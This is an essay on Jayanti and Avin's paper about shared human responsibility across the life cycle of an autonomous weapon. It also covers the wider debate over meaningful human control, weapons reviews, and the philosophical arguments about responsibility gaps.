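# Jayanti and Avin's "It Takes a Village": Shared Responsibility for an Autonomous Weapon

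## The debate on human control of weapons before 2020

*It Takes a Village* is a short paper by Amritha Jayanti and Shahar Avin, which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge published on 10 November 2020. Jayanti and Avin argue that people control an autonomous weapon at many stages, from deciding that the armed forces need it to reviewing how it performed, and share responsibility for what it does. They based the paper on a mock parliamentary inquiry into a fictional civilian death, and used it to test the British government's claim that existing laws and procedures were adequate for such weapons.

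An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Official texts often use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. The definition covers some old and simple machinery. A witness told a House of Lords committee that a weapon can be autonomous without artificial intelligence, and counted a mine as a very rudimentary autonomous weapon, along with air defences on warships. In written evidence to Parliament, Dr Tom Watts noted that such air defences, for example the Phalanx gun, have protected British forces for decades.

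Someone who activates an autonomous weapon chooses a kind of target and the area and period in which the weapon will operate, rather than a particular person to shoot at, as someone firing a rifle does. Engineers have defined the kind of target for the machine by features such as heat, weight or speed, and what the weapon hits depends on what comes within range of its sensors. The user therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, or when, or where. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) treat this as the core of the problem in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross.

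That matters because international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires judgements about particular circumstances. Attackers must distinguish civilians from fighters. They must not launch an attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive relative to the military advantage, and they must call an attack off if the target turns out not to be military. A house stops being a lawful target when the enemy soldiers leave it, and no programmer can know in advance when that will be. There is also no fixed formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage. If the weapon kills the wrong people, there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible, which is known as a responsibility gap.

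An existing safeguard, Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. In Britain, serving military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre carry out these reviews, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022). Each state reviews its own weapons before anyone knows the circumstances of a particular attack.

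The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty. Its member states held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), in which government delegations negotiate and the Red Cross, campaigners and academics also take part. According to *Crunch Time* (2019), an account by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, the Group planned two meetings for 2017 but held only one because it lacked money. The Group adopts its reports by consensus, so a single government can keep a conclusion out of them. According to the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), delegations discussed a binding treaty, a political declaration, further work on how existing law applies, and no new legal measures, but did not settle on any of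 these options.

### Where "meaningful human control" came from

Much of this debate centred on the phrase "meaningful human control", which came from Article 36, a small British organisation named after the provision on weapons reviews and a founding member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In an April 2013 paper, the group welcomed the British government's commitment in parliament that the operation of weapon systems would always remain under human control. But it thought the Ministry of Defence's own doctrine left the commitment so ambiguous that it risked meaning nothing. The group wanted meaningful human control over individual attacks.

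At the CCW's first expert meeting, Article 36 (2014) asked states to support an explicit ban on weapons that operate without "meaningful human control". The phrase spread quickly, though not everyone who used it wanted a ban. The United States kept its own wording: its directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government's *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) explains that this wording reflects a deliberate decision to permit weapons programmed to make "decisions" about targeting.

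Richard Moyes, managing partner of the British group Article 36, explains the reasoning behind its phrase "meaningful human control" most clearly in a background paper (Article 36, 2016). The paper starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts it, without understanding what is going on, does not substantively control the weapon. Human control is therefore required, and it must be substantive. Moyes deliberately left open how much control is enough. When critics complained that "meaningful" was vague, he replied that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until states worked out what control consists of.

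He proposed four elements:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent to its practical users;
- accurate information for the user about the aim of the attack, the weapon and the surroundings in which it will operate;
- a human decision to activate the weapon, made while that information still holds, and some means of stepping in afterwards;
- a framework of accountability, which covers the commander and also the wider system that produces and maintains the weapon.

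### Control over attacks, or over the whole life of a weapon

On a narrow reading, meaningful human control is control over individual attacks. The argument for this reading is that only humans have duties under the law of armed conflict. A machine runs a process whose results a commander has to anticipate, rather than applying a legal rule. The Protocol addresses its rules on precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and it makes the lawfulness of a target depend on the advantage that destroying it offers at the time. Moyes therefore concluded that a person must judge each attack and that a machine may not go on from one attack to the next by itself. The argument does not depend on how good the machine is, because better sensors would not give it legal duties.

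Its weak point is the word "attack". One attack may involve several strikes on several objects, and the law sets no precise limit on its area or length. If a commander sent a weapon to search a whole province for a week and called that a single attack, one human decision would cover every strike. Moyes saw this danger and argued that requiring meaningful control would help limit it, since a legal assessment of a small area over a short time can take account of specific risks to civilians. He also doubted that national weapons reviews would be enough, because autonomy could stretch the concept of an attack and so undermine the tests that reviewers apply. *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), published by his organisation, Article 36, nevertheless considers how states might strengthen these reviews as one means of securing control.

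A wide reading of human control also counts what people do before and after the attack. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, set out three layers: design, development, acquisition and training before hostilities, control over attacks during them, and accountability afterward. They argued that nobody can fully address a lack of control in use without looking at the design process. But they added that commanders at the operational or strategic level cannot make up for a lack of control over a particular attack by pointing to orders given at those levels, so human control must also reach the tactical level.

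Others were willing to drop that condition. The Dutch government favoured what became known as the "wider loop", in which commanders exercise meaningful human control at the planning stage of the targeting process. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a network of academics, considered this too permissive. They also complained more generally that governments, scholars and campaigners kept looking for one formula to fit every weapon and every use.

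By 2019, few participants in the debate denied that design and planning matter. They disagreed about whether control at those stages can substitute for control over the attack. Jayanti and Avin describe the dominant idea of meaningful human control as focused mainly on the final targeting action. That may be a fair description of much of the diplomacy, but it is less fair to Roff and Moyes, who had included design, acquisition and training in their account four years earlier.

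Governments had also moved partway towards the wide reading. In 2018 the GGE affirmed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, and that this responsibility should apply "across the entire life cycle of the weapons system". The Group considered a slide from its Indian chair, Amandeep Singh Gill, that listed "touch points" between people and machines. The list runs from political direction before development, through research and development, testing and certification, deployment and training, and use and abort, to assessment after use.

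### The SIPRI and Red Cross study

In June 2020, Boulanin and colleagues published a study of what control might look like in practice. They drew on the technical and legal literature and on a two-day workshop in Stockholm, where experts worked through fictional but realistic uses of autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air. Some of the experts thought better technology would eventually overcome the legal difficulties, while others thought the law limits autonomy however good the machine is. Both groups accepted that users need three kinds of control.

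Users can control the weapon's parameters: what type of target it may attack, over what area, for how long and with what munitions, and whether it shuts itself off when it strays or malfunctions. They can control the environment of use, for instance by declaring an exclusion zone at sea or putting up barriers and warnings on land to keep civilians out. They can also supervise the weapon while it operates, and veto an attack or switch the weapon off.

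Each kind of control can make up for weakness in another. If an enemy jams the radio link, people can no longer supervise the weapon, so the limits built into it must be stricter. The crew of a ship under fire from many missiles has no time to think about each one, so the restrictions on targets and surroundings must also be tighter. Weapons aimed at people are the hardest case, because a soldier can surrender at any moment and so become unlawful to attack. According to the study, these weapons will probably require human supervision, or outright remote control, in all circumstances.

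Supervision takes more people than one might suppose. The study cites a rule of thumb from the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of humans needed:

N_h = N_v + N_p + 1

Here N_v is the number of vehicles, N_p is the number of payloads they carry, and the last person is a safety officer. Two vehicles with one payload each would need five people. Errors go unnoticed when there are too few people, and coordination suffers when there are too many.

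Human control at the point of use depends on earlier design and training. An operator can limit the search area only if engineers have provided for it, and can intervene usefully only if the display shows what the weapon is doing and the operator has been trained to read it. Boulanin and colleagues therefore want human control considered from the first study of a new weapon, through research and development, to testing, user trials and the legal review. But they criticise the common practice in international discussions of giving every phase equal weight. Involvement at earlier stages, they write, "cannot be a substitute for control measures implemented at the point of use". They argue that designers and reviewers should start with the needs of the specific attack and work backwards.

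### The British position

Britain had held since at least 2013 that no new law was necessary. In a Commons debate that June, which Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013) reproduces, the Foreign Office minister Alistair Burt said that Britain had no plans to develop lethal autonomous robots but would not turn this into a formal moratorium. He said the Geneva Conventions and their protocols were a "sufficiently robust framework".

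How much the assurance constrained Britain depended on what it meant by an autonomous weapon. Under the American definition, like the one given above, a weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention once it is active. The Ministry of Defence set a much higher bar, requiring that an autonomous system be capable of understanding "higher level intent and direction". Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) objects that no such machine was feasible in the foreseeable future, so a statement that Britain had no plans to acquire one could sound progressive without constraining anything. A weapon that picked its own targets from sensor data without such understanding would fall outside the definition. The House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence also wanted a definition in line with the rest of the world's, but the government refused to change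 it.

The criticism seems right on the central point. A Phalanx gun already meets the American test, yet no one would say it understands its commander's intent. Article 36 did see some shift in the British position in a 2018 Ministry of Defence concept note, which accepted that treating autonomy as relative to a task might be more useful. The group advised Britain not to rush to a new definition and urged it to state what human control it considered necessary.

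In December 2017 the UK Foreign Office (2017) still wanted the GGE to concentrate on working definitions of LAWS and of meaningful human control. In August 2018 Britain submitted a working paper, *Human Machine Touchpoints*, which set aside the dispute over definitions on the ground that it might "never reach consensus". Jayanti and Avin (2024) quote the working paper's main points in the reprint of *It Takes a Village*. Britain proposed a "technology-agnostic" focus on human control and a "human-centric, through-life" approach, in which control would be considered across the Defence Lines of Development (the Ministry of Defence's headings for everything a new capability needs, such as training, equipment and logistics) and in the acquisition, deployment and operation of weapons. Britain also said that it tested new weapons against its legal obligations at several stages of development, and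 that its existing institutions built accountability into the whole process.

In *From "pink eyed terminators" to a clear-eyed response*, Moyes (2020) approved of much of Britain's position. Britain accepted that human control depends on limits to a weapon's targets, area, duration and number of strikes, and that operators must be able to understand how the weapon functions. But Moyes rejected the conclusion that existing law is enough. Britain might hold that the law obliges a commander to set the area and duration of an attack, but other states might not agree, and Moyes did not see how the rules could be called adequate while governments interpreted them differently.

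His objection concerns international law. Britain had also claimed that its own institutions already provided accountability at every stage from design to deployment. Jayanti and Avin did not object to considering the whole life of a weapon. They asked experts in military strategy, procurement, weapons development and law whether the British arrangements would work after a civilian had died.

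## The mock inquiry of 2020 and what it found

### The scenario and the interviews

In the scenario for the mock inquiry, a British autonomous weapon kills a civilian during an extraction mission in Egypt. To keep the story realistic, Jayanti and Avin adapted it from one that RAND, an American research institute, wrote for US Air Force planners. The original appears in an appendix to *Sources of Conflict in the 21st Century*, edited by Khalilzad and Lesser (1998). The Egyptian government is close to collapse, armed Islamist groups are targeting Americans, and part of the Egyptian military has joined the rebels. American forces have two to four days to get 17,000 to 20,000 people out of crowded cities. They may fire only when directly threatened, and they often cannot tell whether an aircraft or platoon is friendly.

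The RAND text includes no autonomous weapon and no British troops, but it suits the purpose because soldiers on both sides have the same vehicles, and a machine that recognises targets by heat or shape would be of little help in telling them apart. David Shlapak, who introduces the RAND scenarios, warns that they are not a best estimate of the most likely conflicts, but he found them useful for seeing how separate trends might combine. A story of this kind can bring out questions that an inquiry would face, but it does not show how often such deaths would occur.

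Jayanti and Avin tested their version in a role-play with a group of experts based in Cambridge, then revised it. They used the final version to interview 18 experts in fields that included military strategy, procurement, weapons development, robotics, military ethics, international humanitarian law and domestic military law. Each interview took between 45 and 120 minutes. They describe no session in which the experts responded to one another. The paper only outlines the scenario, without explaining what kind of weapon was involved or what went wrong, and leaves the full text to an online appendix.

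The paper lists four of the questions, which in substance were:

- Who bears the burden of accountability and responsibility?
- What explanations and justifications do people owe for their actions?
- What information does an inquiry need before it can decide who bears that burden?
- Does the weapon's autonomy create any foreseeable gaps?

The third question was closest to the main purpose of the interviews, which was to get experts to discuss what they would need to know before holding anyone accountable.

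### Twenty-seven points in eight stages

The main finding was that "assessing accountability is in the details". The experts' answers covered the whole life of the weapon, and Jayanti and Avin used them to identify 27 intervention points. At each point, people make, or should make, a decision that affects whether the weapon is legal, safe and ethical. Jayanti and Avin grouped the points into eight stages, named the main bodies involved in each, and said the list was not exhaustive.

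In the table, "contractors" means private military companies, such as the paper's examples of BAE Systems, Qinetiq and General Dynamics. DE&S is Defence Equipment and Support, which buys and maintains equipment for the armed forces. "Training" always means training people, not the machine.

| Stage | Intervention points | Main bodies named |
|---|---|---|
| Military need | Defining the need that justifies research, development or purchase; choosing a technical approach in light of political and strategic motives | Ministry of Defence, DE&S, contractors |
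| Technical design | Weighing general usefulness against a specialised design with firmer guarantees; foreseeing conditions of use that may affect performance; recording and passing on known limits and ways of failing | Contractors, Defence Science and Technology, Defence and Security Analysis Division |
| Human-computer interaction | Choosing which data to include; weighing clarity against completeness; deciding how much technical detail to give; providing separate channels to operators, command centres and logs for later investigation | Contractors, Defence Science and Technology, Defence and Security Analysis Division, operators |
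| Testing | Choosing what to measure, how often and in what conditions; simulating enemies and surprises; testing the interaction between user and machine in extreme conditions; testing person and machine as a team | Contractors, DE&S, operators |
| Procurement | Carrying out a robust weapons review; weighing capability against risk; weighing cost against performance; recording these trade-offs so that others can revisit them; choosing the number and type of systems; providing training and guidance; providing maintenance | DE&S, the expert group for the weapons review, contractors |
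| Deployment | Telling commanders about the weapon's abilities, limits and record, and about what is new in the present situation; testing the particular weapon for faults; checking that troops are ready to operate and maintain it; anticipating how non-combatants will react to it | Commanding officers, operators |
| Engagement | Keeping the operator aware of the surroundings and of what limits the weapon; handing over control from one operator to another | Operators |
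| Performance feedback | Reporting faulty actions and poor teamwork between people and machines, so that practice improves | Operators, commanding officers, DE&S, contractors |

Twenty-four of the 27 points come before the weapon is in action, and only two fall under engagement. The number of points in a stage is a weak measure of its importance, because it depends on how finely Jayanti and Avin divided that stage. Procurement has seven fairly specific entries, while performance feedback has a single entry that covers several tasks.

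The paper lists contractors at six of the eight stages, including the first, where officials decide whether the armed forces need the weapon at all. A company that hopes to sell the weapon therefore helps define the need for it. The paper lists commanding officers under deployment and feedback, but only operators under engagement. This is odd because the people with the legal duty to take precautions in an attack will often be commanders.

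The list also has no entry for limiting what kinds of target the weapon can attack, or where and for how long it operates, and none for calling off an attack. The SIPRI and Red Cross study, published five months earlier, had put these controls at the centre of its account. These are surprising omissions from a list of places where people control a weapon, though Jayanti and Avin never claimed the list was complete.

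### The death in Egypt, traced backwards

An invented version of the Egyptian case shows how the stages connect. None of its details comes from the interviews.

Suppose the weapon is an armed drone guarding a convoy of evacuees, and it destroys a pickup truck driven by a civilian. Investigators start with the engagement. Ten minutes earlier, the operator had taken over from a colleague who forgot to mention that families were fleeing along the same road. They then turn to deployment. The commander knew that the drone had done well in desert trials, but nobody had told her that it had never flown over a crowded town. No one had considered that frightened drivers might speed up when they heard the drone and so look like attackers.

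The procurement files show that officials bought the drone to destroy armoured vehicles in open country, and the lawyers reviewed it on that basis. To save money, the officials shortened the operators' training. They recorded this decision, but the record never reached the unit. In testing, nobody simulated a stream of refugees or watched how a tired operator coped with one.

The screen had marked the truck with a red symbol but did not show that the software had rated a harmless explanation almost as likely. The log kept the symbol but not the camera image, so the investigators cannot tell what the operator could have seen. The engineers had known that the software sometimes misidentified loaded pickups as trucks with mounted guns, and had put this in an annex to the manual. Years before, the ministry had asked for one drone that could work anywhere, so the engineers could not guarantee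 its performance in any particular place. Another unit had noticed the same error on an exercise, but its report never reached the manufacturer.

Most of these people could defend what they did. Investigators would question the operator first, though the operator was among the least able to know what was wrong. The list would help the inquiry decide which witnesses to call and which records to demand, but not help much with the verdict, because Jayanti and Avin propose no way of dividing responsibility between the engineer, the official and the commander. The commander could still have kept the drone away from that road, whatever had gone wrong earlier.

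### The three recommendations

Jayanti and Avin first recommend that governments and experts widen their discussion of human control to cover the whole chain, from research to deployment, and the responsibility that people along it share. They accept that control over the final targeting decision is important, but say it accounts for only a fraction of the points at which people exercise control.

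Jayanti and Avin also recommend training everyone who works on autonomous weapons in international humanitarian law, robot ethics, the legality of weapons development and how responsibility is assigned. An engineer who knows the law is more likely to notice when a technical choice has legal consequences. They also see training as protection against a slow decline in standards, which they think geopolitical pressure or financial incentives could easily cause. If many people know the proper procedure, more of them can notice when colleagues stop following it. An engineer who sees a problem but has nobody to report it to can't do much about it, so they add that training must be combined with ways to report problems and transparent procedures.

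The last recommendation is to recognise that some design decisions are political. Jayanti and Avin apply this to how a system decides what to do and what information to show. They want developers to work out which parts of the design process are more political than technical, and who should take part in those decisions.

The paper gives no example, but a simple calculation illustrates the point. Suppose the software estimates a probability p that a vehicle is hostile. Let c be the weight that the designers give to killing a civilian by mistake, and m the weight they give to letting a real attacker through. If they want to keep the expected harm as low as possible, the weapon should fire only when

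p > c / (c + m)

If both errors count equally, the weapon fires whenever p is above 50 per cent. If a civilian death counts nine times as heavily, the threshold rises to 90 per cent. Engineers can measure how accurate the estimate of p is, but they can't find the ratio of c to m by testing. Somebody has to choose that ratio, even if the specification presents it as a technical setting, and the choice determines how much risk Egyptian civilians bear for the sake of the evacuees and the soldiers.

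I think this third recommendation is the strongest of the three in substance, but the published findings support it only indirectly, through entries on what data to include and how much to explain.

### What the interviews can support

The paper presents conclusions without the evidence behind them. It does not quote any of the experts or explain how Jayanti and Avin chose them. Nor does it report how many experts raised each point, so readers cannot tell a point that one roboticist mentioned in passing from one that all 18 insisted on. According to Jayanti and Avin's 2020 abstract, the answers were sometimes complementary and sometimes contradictory, but the paper never describes a disagreement. If, for example, procurement specialists held operators responsible while soldiers held the contractors responsible, that would have been one of the most useful findings to report.

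One well-informed person can establish that procurement officials decide how much training to buy. The interviews are therefore enough to identify decision points, but not to determine which ones matter most or where the present arrangements are likely to fail.

The study's design also made a wide range of answers likely. An inquiry after a death looks backwards, and the interviewers asked what information would be needed to assign accountability. People who work in procurement and weapons development will naturally bring up decisions made at those stages. Their answers do not settle whether such decisions amount to control over an attack, because someone can be accountable for a bad purchase without controlling where the weapon was later used. Jayanti and Avin write only that the points should "arguably" count towards meaningful human control.

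The mock inquiry also had no comparison with an ordinary weapon. Maintenance, training and the trade-off between cost and performance matter for a piloted aircraft too. Having the same experts examine a second case, in which a pilot killed the civilian, would have helped to separate the problems that autonomy creates from those of any complicated weapon. The fourth sample question was about gaps caused by autonomy, but the paper does not report the answers.

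The paper gives no clear verdict on whether existing governance is sufficient. Its recommendations imply that this governance could be better, which is a much weaker claim than saying it would fail.

### Was the debate fixated on targeting?

Jayanti and Avin object to the focus on targeting and call meaningful human control the "idée fixe" of domestic and international discussions. The diplomatic talks provide evidence for this. In *Human control for human rights*, written for Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of a women's peace organisation, Acheson (2018) reported on a day of the August 2018 session. Delegations most often said that the functions needing human control were selecting and engaging targets. Japan would have let a machine select targets as long as a person initiated the attack, while others wanted people to control both steps.

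But the delegations spent part of the same day on the stages of a weapon's life. According to Acheson, Britain's working paper added "national policies" to the beginning of the chair's diagram and damage assessment and lessons learned to the end. Ireland worried that programmers could build social bias into a weapon, and the Red Cross wanted human control over programming and development as well as use. The United Nations report on the session anticipates the recommendation on training by calling for the investment in people and training needed to keep humans accountable throughout development and deployment.

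The complaint is therefore weakest against Britain. Jayanti and Avin quote the British "through-life" approach but do not explain how it fits with their description of the domestic discussion. Ten days after their paper came out, the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots made the opposite complaint in a letter to the defence secretary, Ben Wallace, which Article 36 published. The campaigners worried that Britain's idea of control might focus too heavily on early research and development. They accepted that the whole lifecycle matters but wanted more attention to decisions on the battlefield, including duties to control where and for how long a weapon operates and what it may target.

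Part of the disagreement comes from treating two questions as one. The first is which decisions a machine must never make alone, and the answer will naturally concern targeting. The second is what people must do beforehand so that they can make those decisions well. A government can insist that a human approve every target and also care a great deal about testing. The 2018 session had considered six broad touch points and left later talks to clarify how accountability applies across them. Jayanti and Avin added to the answer to the second question by offering 27 narrower ones and naming the British bodies involved.

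### From "key gaps" to "intervention points"

"It Takes a Village" began as a workshop paper in 2020. Open Book Publishers reprinted it on 3 September 2024 as a ten-page chapter in an anthology of research by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and its associates. By then, according to the publisher's page for the chapter, Jayanti was deputy chief technology officer at the US Federal Trade Commission and Avin was still at the Centre.

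In the 2020 abstract, Jayanti and Avin wrote that the interviews had revealed "key gaps" that every military considering such weapons should address. The highlights at the head of the 2024 version instead refer to a very wide range of intervention points, all of which such a military needs to consider. The newer wording fits better because the paper's findings list decisions that people have to make, without identifying particular ones that nobody is responsible for. The anthology's editors may have made the change, since they prepared research highlights for the volume.

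In their introduction to *An Anthology of Global Risk*, the editors Beard and Hobson (2024) draw a firmer conclusion than the paper does, writing that the results show that narrow policies based on restrictive notions of "human control" are likely to be insufficient. This is a reasonable warning about a policy that covers only the final decision to fire, but the paper does not show that Britain had such a policy.

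Jayanti and Avin called their findings preliminary and promised a full report, which could have supplied the missing counts and disagreements. That report apparently never appeared, and the 2024 reprint still describes it as "under preparation".

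## The comparison with raising a child

### The proverb in the title

The paper's full title, *It Takes a Village: The Shared Responsibility of "Raising" an Autonomous Weapon*, borrows the proverb "it takes a village to raise a child", which means that a whole community brings up a child, not only the parents. People often call the proverb African, but MPR News, in *It takes a village to determine the origins of an African proverb* (2016), could not establish its origin. Lawrence Mbogoni, a professor of African studies, said the proverb matched his childhood in rural Africa, where any adult could rebuke him for misbehaving and would then tell his parents, who also punished him.

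Jayanti and Avin do nothing more with the proverb. Neither the 2024 text nor the 2020 abstract mentions children or parents. Jayanti and Avin write of a "collective responsibility scheme" and of a culture that tries to eliminate "responsibility gaps", but they do not explain who would bear which responsibilities under the scheme. Philosophers had already debated these gaps for more than a decade, and one of the best-known contributors had used a comparison with parents to argue that nobody could fairly be blamed.

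### Sparrow's argument

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are clearly trying to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It has a reason for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources or that the bombing would frighten other troops. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when a machine was flying.

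Sparrow's argument rests on a moral condition for fighting a just war, that someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths. He writes that an army treats people like vermin if it kills them without anyone accepting responsibility, and that their relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and why it happened. There is also a practical reason for the condition, because courts cannot prosecute war crimes if they can't identify a culprit. Sparrow allows for the occasional accident that is nobody's fault, but he objects to weapons whose nature typically makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible.

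He first considers the programmers. They are to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the buyer that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, whoever sends it into battle anyway takes on that risk. A weapon that learns from experience may also act in ways that its programmers could neither predict nor control.

Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when artillery shells land off target. Sparrow thinks this is right for a weapon that is merely inaccurate. But an autonomous weapon picks its own targets, and the commander's orders influence the choice without determining it. Beyond some level of autonomy, punishing commanders means punishing them for a decision they did not make.

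The last candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow holds that a machine can be morally responsible only if people could punish it, and that punishment requires real suffering, such that people would feel they had wronged the machine if it turned out to be innocent. Docking a robot's wages or damaging its parts would not be enough. A machine that could suffer in this way would be a moral person, and its death in battle would matter as much as a soldier's, which would defeat the purpose of sending machines. Sparrow concludes that using autonomous weapons is unethical because it is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

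Sparrow's argument is about future machines with something like beliefs, desires and values, which they can revise for themselves. He says that existing "fire and forget" weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons, so his argument gives no reason to excuse an officer who switches on a Phalanx gun. The paper hardly describes the weapon in the Egyptian scenario, so it is unclear whether the argument applies there.

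Sparrow accepts that requiring human approval for every attack would avoid the problem for a while. He expects armed forces to drop this requirement, because combat is getting faster and enemies can cut the radio link. Even before then, a pilot who fires because a computer has marked an aircraft as hostile relies on the computer's classification. Jayanti and Avin take a similar view, since they also treat the choice of what a system shows its operator as part of the moral problem.

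### Parents and child soldiers

Sparrow writes that blaming programmers for what an autonomous machine does would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care. He uses the family to show that responsibility can end, while Jayanti and Avin's title suggests responsibility that many people share. The two uses do not quite contradict each other, because Sparrow is talking about children who have left and the proverb is about children who are still growing up. They differ on whether a weapon ever leaves the care of the people who made it and sent it out.

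Sparrow also compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers. Children can act on their own decisions, so the adults who give the orders do not fully control what happens. Sparrow notes that a child assassin might be a more reliable way to kill a particular enemy than a bomb dropped from a great height, but might still kill someone else. Yet children don't understand the moral meaning of killing well enough to deserve punishment for it. They therefore fall between simple tools, whose users are responsible for what the tools do, and adults, who are responsible for their own actions. Sparrow expects autonomous weapons to enter this middle region and finds it hard to imagine them leaving it.

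The example arguably works against him, because when a child with a rifle shoots a civilian, most people blame whoever supplied the rifle. Simpson and Müller (2015) make this reply in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, using the example of the Lord's Resistance Army, which abducted and armed children in Uganda and neighbouring countries. They hold its leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants responsible for the killings the children carried out. It is negligent to entrust a dangerous tool to someone who is not competent to use it, just as it is negligent to let a learner driver take a car out alone.

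Simpson and Müller accept that real gaps in responsibility can occur. In 1993, two ten-year-old boys in Britain murdered a toddler, James Bulger. If the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen it, nobody was fully responsible for his death. An autonomous weapon is different because somebody always arms it and sends it out to kill, which no adult had done with those boys.

Another reply relies on command responsibility, which holds commanders responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of the danger and failed to act. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, illustrates it with Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who took part in the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl and killed her parents and younger sister. Green had already told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. His guilt did not excuse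 the superiors who left him on duty. Schieman compares autonomous weapons with teenagers, to whom the law gives limited permissions because their judgement is still unreliable. Commanders should likewise allow a weapon to do less than it seems capable of.

Both replies are convincing when there has been a warning, and Green's superiors had several. They are harder to defend when a weapon has passed every reasonable test and then does something that nobody had cause to expect. Schieman is willing to accept some unfairness here, arguing that command has always been a heavy burden. That concedes a good deal to Sparrow, who never denied that a state could make the officer answer for the weapon but argued that doing so would be unfair.

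### Where the village image fits and where it fails

Jayanti and Avin do not cite Sparrow or apply their proverb to his argument, so what follows is an interpretation of their title, not a summary of their views.

The image fits because many people shape a weapon's behaviour before it acts alone. Sparrow considers only the programmers, the commander and the machine. The paper's eight stages also include the people who asked for the weapon, tested it, bought it and trained its operators, so an inquiry has more conduct to examine and is more likely to find a fault. This does not refute Sparrow, because examining more people does not help if none of them could have predicted the attack. Jayanti and Avin also want operators to report faulty actions so that others can correct them, much as Mbogoni's neighbours told his parents what he had done.

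But unlike a weapon, a child grows into a person who can answer for their own actions. Article 5 in the 2026 online text of the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child* recognises the role of parents, and in some places of the extended family or community, in guiding a child in a way that fits the child's "evolving capacities". As the child matures, adults direct less and the child takes over the responsibility they give up. A better weapon may need less supervision, but it does not take over any of its supervisors' responsibility. This difference also weakens Sparrow's comparison with parents. He believes that machines will never become moral persons, and if he is right, a weapon cannot leave its makers' care as a grown child does.

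After a bad mission, an armed force can withdraw a weapon and a manufacturer can change its software, but parents cannot recall a grown child or rewrite its character. Once the radio link fails, it may be too late to stop a particular strike, but there is still time to prevent the next one. The people who "raised" the weapon keep a power that parents lose, which is a reason to hold them responsible for longer than parents.

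The most serious mismatch is that a child raised by a village usually still has parents. Any adult could scold Mbogoni, but his parents heard about it and dealt with him themselves. Under the provision in CRIN's *Article 18*, from the same United Nations treaty, parents or guardians have "the primary responsibility" for a child's upbringing, and the state must help them. Jayanti and Avin usually list several "main related stakeholders" at each stage, but they don't say which one leads or give anyone primary responsibility for the weapon as a whole.

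The proverb is also about a community that looks after one of its own. The Egyptian civilians whom a British weapon endangers do not belong to the village that raises it and have no say in how the village raises it.

### Many hands

If nobody takes the place of the parents, sharing responsibility may leave no one answerable. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Sparrow's gap comes from the machine's autonomy, but the problem of many hands can also arise without an autonomous machine, as when a bridge collapses. Each person made a small contribution and can say somebody else was responsible, and none did anything bad enough to deserve the blame for a death.

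Some invented figures show how this happens. Suppose ten people each make a defensible compromise, and each compromise independently adds a one in 1,000 chance that the weapon will kill a civilian on a given mission. The chance of a death from at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^10 ≈ 0.01

or about one in 100. All ten can argue that one in 1,000 was an acceptable risk, but nobody decided whether one in 100 was.

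Simpson and Müller would give that decision to public authorities. They compare it to deciding what loads, temperatures and earthquakes a bridge must withstand, and call the required reliability its "tolerance level". Engineers must build to that level, an official must inspect the work, and drivers must keep to the weight limit. The driver is responsible if a seven-ton truck brings down a bridge marked for five tons, but if it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. For an autonomous weapon, the tolerance level would specify how reliably it must avoid attacking civilians. Authorities would be to blame if they failed to regulate the weapon, engineers if they failed to build it to the standard, and commanders if they used it outside the permitted conditions.

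This scheme also leaves a responsibility gap. If a once-in-300-years flood sweeps the bridge away, nobody is to blame, because the money needed to withstand it was better spent elsewhere. Simpson and Müller accept that a weapon might likewise meet its standard and still attack, say, one civilian for every 100 combatants, and that nobody would be to blame for those deaths.

Jayanti and Avin attach two conditions. Civilians must face a lower risk of unjust death from a force that includes autonomous weapons than from an all-human force, and that risk must be as low as the technology allows. An army may not expose civilians to more danger, however many of its own soldiers that would save.

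Sparrow would presumably not be satisfied, since he wants it to be possible to hold someone responsible for each death. Simpson and Müller reject that demand and think the fair distribution of risk matters more. Their scheme is a better answer to the problem of many hands, because it gives each group a specific duty and makes someone responsible for the total risk.

A tolerance level would not be easy to apply in an inquiry into a single death. Simpson and Müller point out that one patient's hallucinations cannot show whether a malaria drug causes them more often than it should. Investigators of the death in Egypt would likewise need the weapon's record across many missions. Jayanti and Avin's list includes weighing capability against risk during procurement, which is the closest it comes to a tolerance level, but they do not say who would set the limit.

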